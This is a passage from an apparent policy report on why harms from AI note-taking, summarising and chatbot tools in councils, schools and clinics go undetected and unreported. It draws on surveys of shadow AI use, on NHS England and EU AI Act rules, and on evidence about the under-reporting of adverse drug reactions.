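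Testing for gender bias takes expertise. Rickman tried three standard programs for scoring how positive a text is, and had to discard one because it gave different scores to the original descriptions when only the gender changed. The code is public, but a low-resource deployer has nobody to run it. It may also not know which model to test, since the LSE says it is unclear which models councils are using.

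The study tested fairly small models, now more than two years old, on short texts from one authority. It is good evidence that a summarising tool can have this fault, but weak evidence about any product that a council uses today. Llama 3 did not show the fault, but that does not settle much about the model, because Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in Gemma when they summarised Wikipedia content.

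*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found gender bias in 15 of the 16 studies that tested for it. Those studies needed many comparisons. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, researchers swapped the gender in 50 heart patients' notes and used 10,000 prompts to compare how accurately OpenAI's GPT-4o diagnosed the two versions. A clinic would normally enter each patient once, so it would have no second version to compare.

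Some harms in schools involve no single event that anyone could notice. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) lists the effect of over-reliance on AI on education as a harm that rarely appears as a separate incident. A teacher might notice that pupils write slightly worse than last year's, but there could be many explanations that don't involve a chatbot.

### What social workers found in their records

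The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of note-taking tools is the best available account of staff finding such errors at work. Its interviews took place in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an English advice organisation. Bruff, one of the researchers, said in the webinar that the team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. The rest were with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities.

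Most of the social workers liked the tools and said they saved time, but they also described several kinds of error. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the social worker whose summary falsely mentioned suicidal thoughts, who said it could have had consequences later "if I hadn't checked that and it had gone into the case note". Another had seen a child's file with the wrong names, or an irrelevant passage about somebody's cat, after a colleague had failed to proofread properly.

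Other errors were in emphasis and tone. CELCIS records Bruff's example of a document that mentioned the weather or a family's pets when it should have focused on the parents' arguments, which were distressing the child. One social worker called the tool's language about the children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

None of the interviewees said that such errors were getting into their own records, and they were confident that they caught them. But some were worried about possible AI errors they had seen in colleagues' work. People who agree to an interview about AI may be more careful than their colleagues, but a simpler explanation is that people cannot count the errors they miss, so their own records look clean to them. If so, a council that asks its staff whether the tool has put errors in their files will get honest answers that underestimate the errors.

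The study does not establish how common the errors are. Bruff explained that councils evaluate the tools separately and tend to measure efficiency, so nobody has the figures needed to calculate a rate.

### How a tool's error becomes a person's

Someone who finds a false sentence still has to connect it to the tool, and ordinary good practice can make that difficult. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the same webinar that the council had trained 1,100 staff to use Magic Notes and had about 300 regular users. Staff must edit every note before copying it into the council's case system, and they take responsibility for it. Managers check, among other things, that records don't look as though AI produced them. The vendor deletes the transcripts within 90 days.

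Each of these rules has a good reason, such as protecting privacy or getting staff to read what they sign, but together they remove most of the clues to which words the tool wrote. Unless somebody has kept the tool's first draft, a person who opens the file a year later finds one text in one style, with a social worker's name on it and no transcript to compare it with. They can ask the social worker, who has made hundreds of visits since and may not remember.

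The most obvious explanation is that the social worker made a mistake, which is true in a sense because checking the note was part of the job. Professional Social Work Magazine reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors that began in the tool. A manager who treats the false sentence as poor record-keeping will probably arrange more training, and the investigation will end without anyone examining the software.

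Hoffmann avoids this either-or choice by counting an error as a harm from AI even if a person should have caught it. But the framework requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, and a council that has kept neither the draft nor the transcript may be unable to show one. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally cannot tell which underlying model a system uses. A family's lawyer might therefore suspect the note-taking tool without knowing which model developer to contact.

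The person in the file may not know that AI was involved. Morgan said that his staff explain the tool on home visits and let people refuse it, and that in office meetings they tell people when they are using it. Practice elsewhere varies. Bruff found that when someone did not want a recording, some social workers dictated their notes into the tool in the car afterwards. This respects the wish not to be recorded, but the person could reasonably believe that no AI was involved. Consent can also mean little in a crisis, or when cognitive difficulties make the explanation hard to follow.

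Occasionally an error is glaring enough for people to trace it. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, drafted documents with ChatGPT. The text referred to a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection. Sleep and colleagues warn that many harmful systems will never become so visible. If ChatGPT had instead made the child's situation sound slightly less urgent than it was, readers might have taken the wording for the worker's own judgment.

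### Who tests the tools

An organisation can look for faults in a tool before they hurt anyone by testing it on its own data. The best figures on such testing come from American hospitals and cover predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota's summary, about 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that checks were more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals relying on models from their electronic records vendor tested less.

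A US government analysis of the 2024 survey by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, breaks the answers down further. These are the shares of hospitals with predictive AI that had evaluated most or all of their models on local data:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
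| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Belonging to a hospital system made far more difference than size. The gap in evaluating models for accuracy was 35 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, but 9 points between the largest and smallest hospitals. One likely reason is that a system can employ a few specialists to test a model for all its hospitals, and the survey counted evaluations that used the system's data.

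These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their AI. Only about half of those invited replied, and the survey relied on their own reports without assessing the quality of their tests. Another 15% of hospitals with predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked it for bias. Small tests can also miss rare faults. A hospital that tries a model on 300 past cases has an 86% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 2,000 cases.

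Testing may be weaker still for tools that write text. A summary has no single correct version to compare it with, unlike a readmission forecast, which eventually turns out right or wrong. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that about a third of hospitals with predictive models did not consistently do any of the three kinds of check. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024.

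Adoption has since spread quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 survey and found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 73% used AI to write notes from recorded consultations. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their records vendor, and only 29% had any they had developed themselves. After adjusting for other characteristics, critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI but about equally likely to use generative AI. Small, remote hospitals are therefore adopting generative tools with less experience than other hospitals of using predictive tools, which are easier to test.

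There appears to be no comparable survey of small clinics, schools or councils. For councils, the nearest evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews. Bruff said that some councils had evaluated their note-taking tools in depth and involved people with experience of care, while many poorer councils wanted to do this but could not. Managers also felt pressure to prove savings. Professional Social Work Magazine mentions one manager who wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A pilot that counts only visits or minutes can seem successful even when false sentences are going into the files. Councils cannot rely on other people's tests either. Parker notes that they have no detailed information on how the products compare for bias or accuracy.

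### Whether staff who know the case catch the errors

A social worker who was in the room can spot errors in the software's output much more easily than any outside tester. The one who found the invented suicidal thoughts knew at once that the client had never mentioned them. Social workers also don't automatically approve whatever the software produces. Some of the institute's interviewees checked the output line by line, so thoroughly that the tool saved them no time.

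This knowledge helps most when the error is a false statement about a conversation the reader remembers. An omission is harder to catch, because the reader has to recall something that is not on the page. When a tool summarises an old file, the reader may have no memory to rely on. Rickman notes that care records often span decades and that staff cannot practically read them in full, which is a main reason for wanting summaries. A social worker who knows Mrs Smith well still cannot see how the tool would have described a man with the same needs.

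Careful checking is also hard to keep up when it rarely finds anything. If serious errors are as rare as in the clinic example, a social worker could easily go a year without meeting one, and two minutes per summary will start to seem enough. Morgan answers that staff must not become complacent and that the council's quality checks have to protect them. That is reasonable where managers have time to read the records, but managers were not at the visit and would struggle to recognise a plausible falsehood.

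Parker also suggests, in the tools' favour, that their notes may be as good as an overworked social worker's own, or better. If so, a council could be right to keep using the tool even though it sometimes invents things. The council would also find the fault harder to detect, because the total number of errors in its files might fall while a new kind of error appeared.

Staff can catch an error without recognising that the tool is faulty. A social worker who deletes a false sentence protects the family, but unless the worker keeps a copy or tells someone, the deletion destroys what may be the only evidence that the tool produced it.

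## AI tools used without purchase or approval

Unapproved use, or shadow AI, means using an AI tool at work that the organisation has not bought, assessed or authorised. A council knows about a note-taking tool it has bought, but if a social worker pastes notes into a free chatbot on a personal phone, a manager who later finds a false sentence in the file has no reason to suspect AI. Surveys show that many clinicians and most teachers use AI in their jobs, but few of these surveys cover whether the use was approved. The effect on reporting is largely an inference, because the surveys measure how many people use AI, not what happens after an error.

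### How common it is

The clearest figures on who supplies the tools come from British family doctors (GPs). For *How are GPs using AI*, the Nuffield Trust, a health research body, worked with the Royal College of General Practitioners on a survey that the Nuffield Trust dates to summer 2025. Of the 2,108 GPs who answered, 28% said they used AI tools in their clinical practice. In all, 13% used tools from the practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used a mixture. So 15% of GPs, and over half of those using AI, had brought in at least one tool of their own. Some of this use may have been approved, since many GPs are partners who run the practice, and a partner who signs up for a chatbot has arguably approved it.

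Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking about permission in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. In January 2025 they asked 1,005 UK GPs whether they had ever purposely used generative AI in any aspect of clinical practice, and 249 (25%) said yes. In answer to a separate question, 35 GPs said their employer had prohibited these tools and 107 said their employer had encouraged their use. So at most 14% of the users were ignoring a ban they knew of, and at least 57% knew of no encouragement from their employer. Most of the users probably had no instructions from their employer about AI, and so were not defying a ban.

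Other surveys measure only use. The Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026) and Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* (2026), which presents figures from the polling app Teacher Tapp, both cover teachers in England. Hello Rayo's *Teachers say critical thinking among students is declining due to AI use* reports a National Education Union survey. Carter's *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (2026) surveyed American nurses, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians* (2025) covers British physicians. The Copyright Agency, an Australian body that collects fees for authors and publishers, covers councils in *The rise of Generative AI in local government* (2025).

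| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | 494 primary and 497 secondary teachers, December 2025 | Had they used generative AI tools in their role as a teacher? | Primary 82%, secondary 78% |
| Wespieser | About 8,000 to 10,000 teachers, November and December 2025 | How often did they use AI for schoolwork? | Most used it weekly, 12% never had |
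| Hello Rayo | 9,408 teachers, 2026 | Did they use AI tools for day-to-day work? | 76% |
| Carter | 1,136 nurses, June and July 2026 | Had they used a generative AI tool for a work-related task in the past 12 months? | 65% |
| Royal College of Physicians | 571 physicians, June 2025 | How often did they use AI tools in clinical practice? | 31% at least weekly, 30% never |
| Copyright Agency | Just over 200 council employees, September 2025 | Had they used generative AI for work? | More than half |

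These surveys don't distinguish teachers who use AI through a school licence from those who use a secret account. The totals also vary a good deal with how each survey defines use. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that 53% of American teachers of core subjects were using AI by 2025. K-12 Dive reports a figure of 85% of teachers for the 2024–25 school year, from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The center's *Hand in Hand* counts teachers as users if they have used AI in class in any one of several listed ways, which probably explains part of the gap.

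Many staff could not say whether their use of AI is approved, because their workplace has not decided. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers from February and March 2026. It found that 18% had received formal guidance, such as a written policy, on at least one of ten tasks. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had none. Of the nurses in Carter's study, 33% said their workplace had no policy on AI in patient care and 21% did not know whether it had one. Poorer schools may have less guidance. According to RAND, 13% of principals in the highest-poverty schools reported guidance on AI in 2023–24, compared with 25% in the lowest-poverty schools.

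The evidence on councils is thinner. Gerald Young of the MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed about 2,000 American state and local government employees and told ICMA, an association of local government managers, that many already used AI, often without formal direction. RNZ (2025) reported on a New Zealand public-sector union's survey in which ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 41% of respondents. In both cases, managers may have known about the use and accepted it.

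### What buying a tool provides

Suppose two GP surgeries each find a wrong drug dose in a referral letter drafted with AI. The first surgery bought its drafting tool and assessed it before use. At the second, a doctor pasted her notes into a personal ChatGPT account.

The first surgery's practice manager can find the tool in its inventory and see that AI could have written the letter. The second surgery's manager has only a letter with a doctor's name on it, and nothing to show that AI could have written it. VNG's *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI-verordening* (2025), from the association of Dutch municipalities, advises councils to list their AI systems and sort them by risk.

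A surgery that bought its tool from a vendor can read the instructions for use to find out whether the tool was meant to handle doses and what checks the vendor expected. A general chatbot has terms of use but usually no instructions for writing referral letters, so it is harder to tell whether the chatbot malfunctioned or the doctor misused it.

Anyone investigating what happened needs the logs. One Dutch municipality's policy, in Gemeenteblad (2025), requires AI tools to record which staff used them, when and how. The first surgery may be able to retrieve such a record, if the vendor hasn't deleted it. At the second, the conversation is in the doctor's own account. She can show it to the manager, but she can also delete it, and she takes it with her if she changes jobs.

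Somebody then has to decide whether to report the error. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations that adopt note-taking tools to assign a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. The second surgery has nobody in that role for ChatGPT because it hasn't officially adopted it.

A surgery with a contract and a named contact at the vendor has someone to write to and some right to an answer, while a doctor with a consumer account has only a help page and a feedback button. In a 2026 letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England told boards to secure contractual rights to address poor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

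One advantage of the thumbs-down button is that complaints go straight to the model's developer, since OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it. But OpenAI may not learn from a click that the user is a doctor, that the text went into a patient's letter, or that anyone acted on it.

Approved purchases often fall short of this ideal too. SSLMCs, a body representing local GPs in England, called it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer. Training to practitioner level costs £475, and places are limited. For a small surgery, the practical difference between a bought tool and an unapproved one can therefore be smaller than it appears on paper.

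### Free trials, built-in features and personal accounts

Much everyday use falls somewhere between a proper purchase and a secret account. The table gives typical arrangements, though products differ.

| | Built-in feature | Free trial | Personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Covers the main software | Standard online terms | Between the employee and the company |
| Contact | General support desk | A salesperson, for now | Help page |
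| Inventory | Lists the main software only | Often no entry | No entry |
| Logs | An administrator may have access | May disappear with the trial | In the employee's account |
| Person responsible | Whoever manages the main software | Whoever signed up | The employee |

Built-in features may be the most common of the three in schools. Wespieser notes that four in five teachers in England use Outlook and over one in five use Gmail, so most schools already have Microsoft or Google systems with AI included. General tools such as Copilot and Gemini often need no further purchase. A school that assessed its email software in 2020 has a contract and an inventory entry for it, but may never have considered whether the software should draft pupils' reports. Clinics have the same problem since, according to NHS England's guidance, plug-ins to existing software can work as note-taking tools.

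Free trials are time-limited, which makes rare faults hard to see. NHS England lets pilots of note-taking tools continue for up to four months, provided nobody uses them to bypass the rules. The hypothetical clinic whose drafting tool occasionally gets a dose wrong would write about 100 letters in four months and have roughly a 5% chance of seeing the fault. If a patient came to harm a month after the trial ended, the clinic might no longer have the account it needed to retrieve the letter's first draft.

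Staff can also use an approved tool in unapproved ways. NHS England warns that a user's instructions can lead a note-taking product to generate something beyond its intended purpose, even if the user didn't mean it to. The clinic then has all the documents that came with the purchase, but none covers what the tool did.

### NHS England's warning about note-taking tools

England's health service has had the most public dispute over unapproved AI. NHS England published the first version of its guidance on note-taking tools on 27 April 2025. By mid-June its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, had warned in a letter, without giving a count, that tools which did not comply with NHS standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice" (quoted in Healthcare Management, *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*). BusinessCloud,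 a trade news site, reported that unapproved tools were often on free trials or lacked formal commissioning.

Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) reports that the letter told organisations not to proceed with such tools and made the local NHS trust, the practice or the individual clinician liable for using them. SSLMCs' summary says the letter also required any tool that summarised consultations to have at least the lowest class of medical device status, and required practices to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment first. Practices could ask their integrated care board, the regional NHS body, for help, but many boards could not yet provide it consistently.

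NHS England then made compliant tools easier to find. It opened a registry of suppliers on 16 January 2026, according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026). The registry listed 19 suppliers by late March, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks that their evidence is complete but does not endorse the products, so a practice still has to assess the tool it chooses.

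On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, which regulates medical devices, changed part of the test. It confirmed in guidance that some tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A tool that failed the test in June 2025 only because it lacked device status might not have needed that status. This makes compliance easier for small practices, but it also leaves the makers of those tools with no duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA. Reporting now depends more on each organisation's own arrangements. In an accompanying letter, NHS England asked boards to ensure that "incident reporting arrangements are clear and understood", but it sent the letter to trusts, integrated care boards and regional teams, not directly to GP practices.

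None of this is much help to a doctor using a personal account. NHS England's guidance expressly excludes individuals who use unauthorised applications outside their organisation's supervision. The June 2025 warning gave such users good reason to stop, but it also gave any who carried on good reason to keep quiet about their use.

### Reporting the harm means admitting the use

A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a letter she drafted with ChatGPT can correct it in seconds. Reporting the error would reveal that she used a tool her surgery had not approved, and perhaps that she gave a patient's details to an outside company. Fear of blame discourages reporting in many professions, but here she may have broken a rule just by using the tool.

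Employers' policies can make the conflict worse. In *Guidance for education professionals on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Northern Ireland's Department of Education asks staff to be open about where and how they use generative AI. The next item in the same list calls for "enhanced disciplinary and safeguarding procedures in case of misuse". Both are reasonable, but a teacher who has used an unapproved chatbot to write a pupil's support plan cannot tell whether speaking up will be treated as openness or as an admission of misuse.

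Under data protection law, reporting harm from an unapproved tool can also mean admitting to a data breach. The Dutch data protection authority says that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules, and that entering personal data in this way is a data breach (Security Management, *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI-chatbot*). The organisation may then have 72 hours to notify the authority. An employee who only wanted to warn colleagues about a wrong dose could start a formal investigation into her own conduct.

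In the Nuffield Trust's survey, 80% of GPs who used AI tools they had obtained themselves were concerned about professional liability, the same share as among those using tools their practice had selected. People evidently use these tools despite worrying about liability, but the worry could easily keep them from talking about it.

Some reports do reach regulators. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) describes how the Dutch city of Eindhoven reported a data leak after employees uploaded personal data to public AI tools. The Dutch data protection authority has received more reports of breaches caused by workplace chatbots, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. Organisations file these reports because the law requires them to. The reports concern what staff typed into the chatbot and need not mention any harm caused by its answers.

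### Who becomes the deployer or the provider

The EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether an organisation is the deployer when its staff use a chatbot without permission. Article 3 defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. A teacher at an Irish school who marks coursework with ChatGPT on her own phone is using it for work, so the exception doesn't apply, but either she or the school could be the deployer.

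The school can be seen as the deployer because it can act only through its staff, and marking is its work. Data protection practice supports this view, since Eindhoven reported the leak as its own even though individual employees had caused it. The teacher can be seen as the deployer because the definition includes individuals, and a school that had banned ChatGPT never had authority over her account. A school that knew about the marking and let it continue would find it harder to argue that the teacher was the deployer. If a ban does help an organisation avoid being the deployer, the organisation also has a legal reason not to check too closely whether staff obey it.

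Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. Evaluating learning outcomes is a high-risk use, so the Irish school might become the provider of a marking system by using a chatbot to mark. It would then have the duties of a software company, such as technical documentation, an assessment before use, post-market monitoring and reports of serious incidents.

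It is doubtful whether one teacher's prompt "modifies" anything. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and the teacher has changed none of those. But Article 25 explicitly names deployers and general-purpose systems, so it must cover some repurposing by users. A school that writes standing instructions for a chatbot, calls it the marking assistant and tells every department to use it seems much closer to modifying the intended purpose than a teacher who tries it once.

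The question could affect many schools. Among secondary teachers in England who had used generative AI, 34% told the Department for Education that they used it for tasks in a category covering assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback. Teacher Tapp found that 46% of teachers who had used AI for schoolwork had used it for marking, while only 7% in the National Education Union's survey said they would do so. English schools are outside the Act, and the surveys asked questions too different to give a single estimate, but marking with AI is clearly not rare.

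If the school did become the provider, a report of harm could be less likely to reach the company behind the chatbot. That company would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would normally have to cooperate with the school, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the school with a product it cannot inspect and no right to the company's help. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so it will not apply to schools until December 2027.

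*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) treats doctors' use of ChatGPT for diagnosis as unauthorised under EU medical device law, because the product has not passed the assessment that medical devices need. But a product counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for medical use, so a doctor's question about a rare disease doesn't by itself give OpenAI a device manufacturer's duty to report.

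### Bans, amnesties and approved tools

A ban is easy to write and understand, and it may be the right choice for very sensitive records, but there is little evidence that bans alone determine what people do. Blease and colleagues found higher use among GPs whose employers had prohibited generative AI than among those whose employers had not. However, only 35 GPs were under a ban, and the difference could simply mean that people who use a tool are more likely to know the rule about it. In the Department for Education's survey, just 10% of the teachers who had never used generative AI gave a school restriction as a reason. Uncertainty about the rules may deter some people, since Carter found that nurses who did not know whether their workplace had a policy were less likely to use AI than nurses who knew it had none. Carter did not test whether uncertainty makes people more or less open about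 using AI.

Petersson and colleagues argue that when official systems don't meet doctors' needs, banning unapproved AI tools may make doctors' use of them less visible. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, agree that health systems must do more than ban these tools, and add that approving tools quickly is not enough without public trust. The argument about bans is plausible, but Petersson and colleagues' Swedish study did not compare workplaces with and without them, and Rader and Brownstein's piece is a commentary with no new data.

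The Swedish study is more informative about disclosure. In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers surveyed 357 physicians who used AI, with open questions about how it had changed their work and what influenced their decision to use it. The researchers didn't ask about unapproved tools, but physicians volunteered that they consulted ChatGPT through personal accounts and private devices, for second opinions, letters to patients and rare diagnoses. This surprised the researchers enough that they restarted their analysis. They had promised the physicians anonymity and a payment of about $148. In *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, an interview study in China, the researchers also kept disclosures of unapproved use confidential, and treated them as signs of unmet needs, not misconduct. All the nurses who used outside tools said they had first removed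 patients' identifying details, which may be true but was also the safest answer to give.

People will evidently admit unapproved use to an outsider who cannot punish them, but they may be less willing to tell a manager. An employer can encourage them with an amnesty, which is a promise not to discipline staff for past use that they disclose, usually before a deadline. At best, the employer learns which tools its staff depend on and can start an inventory. But it can forgive only breaches of its own rules. It cannot waive the duty to notify a data breach or a patient's right to sue, or stop a professional regulator from pursuing the case, so a cautious doctor might still say nothing. Harm may also appear a year after the deadline, so a standing promise not to punish people for the use they reveal when they report an error would suit incident reporting better. None of these studies compares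 what staff disclose under a ban with what they disclose under an amnesty, so the case for either promise is based on reasoning about incentives.

Approved alternatives help more directly, because they give the organisation the logs and the vendor contact whether or not staff become more candid. Staff seem willing to use them. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in a hospital medicine division at the Mayo Clinic, where 18 of 20 respondents reported using the model at the start and 15 of 17 at the end. The pilot was tiny and did not measure whether anyone gave up a personal account or reported an error.

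The Mayo Clinic can also afford to run such a pilot. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, GPs in deprived areas were less likely to use AI, particularly tools provided by their practice. The Royal College of General Practitioners warned in *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) that this could widen health inequalities. A small practice may do better to start with the software it already owns, by deciding which built-in AI features staff may use and naming someone to receive reports of problems. The Nuffield Trust advises practices to discuss all AI use openly and to consider a local protocol that covers approved tools and the reporting of adverse events.

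## How often harms go unreported in other sectors, and why

Health professionals leave most suspected reactions to medicines unreported. Yet a nurse who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient is much better placed to report it than a social worker who finds a false sentence in an AI summary, because the medicine's name is on the packet, the country has a form for such reports, and the law may require her to send one. Figures from medicine, hospitals, workplaces and schools' cyber security are only indirect evidence about AI.

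### Reactions to medicines

Pharmacovigilance, the detection and study of harms from medicines after they go on sale, relies heavily on spontaneous reporting. Someone has to notice a suspected harm and choose to report it. The standard estimate of how many harms go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the results) of 82% to 98%.

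To measure an under-reporting rate, researchers first search one place thoroughly for suspected reactions, for instance by reading every record on a ward or questioning patients about their symptoms. They then check how many of these are in the official reporting system. If they find 200 and the system holds 12 of them, the under-reporting rate is 188 out of 200, or 94%.

The estimated rate of under-reporting can be too low or too high. Even an intensive search misses some reactions, and staff probably didn't report those either, so the true rate may be higher. But a search also finds mild, familiar effects, such as nausea from an antibiotic, which many countries don't ask anyone to report. Counting these raises the estimate, even though leaving them unreported does little harm to safety.

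Serious reactions are a fairer test, and most of those go unreported too. In general practice, five studies pointed to a median under-reporting rate of 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was also 95%. Across another 19 studies, each of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

Even drug reactions that are hard to overlook can go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually a reaction to a drug, the skin comes away in sheets and many patients die. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, of which the national monitoring programme had received 4%. Australian studies of severe reactions found higher reporting rates. One hospital had reports for 71.6% of its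 patients with severe skin reactions, and several hospitals had recorded 43.7% of life-threatening allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs in their own reporting systems. Part of the difference may be that reporting to one's own hospital is easier than reporting to a national body.

Hazell and Shakir found no significant difference in under-reporting between general practice and hospitals. A family doctor's surgery rarely has a safety department, so if small sites always reported less than large ones, the gap should have appeared here. But the review compared only ten general practice studies with eight hospital studies that used a variety of methods, which is too little to show that the two report equally. It also can't show whether a surgery with two doctors reports less than one with twenty.

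All of these studies are at least 20 years old, and much reporting has since moved from paper to the web. The newest estimate suggests that the move has not solved the problem. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) covers four hospitals in Switzerland, where the law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that put someone in hospital. From 2018 to 2022 the four hospitals together sent an average of 18 reports a year. The researchers used diagnosis codes to find likely cases from 2023, read the patients' records until they had confirmed 200, and estimated that the hospitals admit roughly 500 people a year because of a drug reaction.

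The hospitals' 18 reports equal less than 4% of the 500 admissions, and the true share is lower because some of the reports were for reactions that had not caused an admission. Poisonings, such as overdoses of sedatives, made up 28% of the confirmed cases. The official definition covers these, but a doctor treating an overdose might not think of it as a side effect to report. Excluding poisonings leaves about 360 admissions a year, of which the hospitals reported at most 5%.

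### Why health professionals don't report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed a list of reasons for not reporting, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Researchers have since added to the list and reworded it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, sorted the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries into an expanded version. These are the main reasons:

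| Reason | What it means | Studies naming it | Average share of respondents giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what to report, where or how | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Putting it off, forgetting, or having no time or interest | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
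| Insecurity | Believing it is nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Legal worries | Fear of ending up in a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back after earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

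The third column gives the percentage of studies that named each reason. The 86.2% for ignorance means that 56 of the 65 studies named it, not that 86.2% of health professionals don't know how to report. The last column is closer to a share of people, although it averages figures from only the studies that named the reason.

The two columns give different impressions of which reasons matter most. Only a third of the studies named a missing form, but in those studies about as many respondents gave that reason as gave ignorance. Only six studies named lack of feedback, but nearly three in ten of their respondents mentioned it. Researchers who don't ask about feedback will seldom find that it matters, so the ranking partly reflects what they thought to ask.

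Ignorance also comes first partly because the category is so wide. It covers doctors who don't realise that a drug caused a rash, those who realise but have never heard of the reporting scheme, and those who think the scheme wants only serious cases. Training might help all three, but they stopped at different stages of the reporting process.

Some people never report because they never notice anything to report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a reaction. Of those 55, 78% said they had never noticed a suspected reaction and would have reported one if they had. Of the 77 who had reported at least once, only 51% said they always did. This is probably because people who have learned to recognise reactions also know how many they have failed to report. If so, a manager has little reason to be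 reassured by a colleague who has never reported anything and sees no problem with that.

People's stated reasons for not reporting are weak evidence. Most of the studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed were surveys at a single point in time, and it is easier to tell a researcher that you were busy than that you were afraid of a lawsuit. Lack of time is still a plausible reason. In the Swiss study, compiling and sending a confirmed case took a median of eight minutes. For 500 cases, that comes to roughly 67 hours a year across four hospitals. This would be a small part of one person's job, but no one person had that job, so the work fell to whichever doctor was treating the patient and had other patients waiting.

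### Patients and poorer health systems

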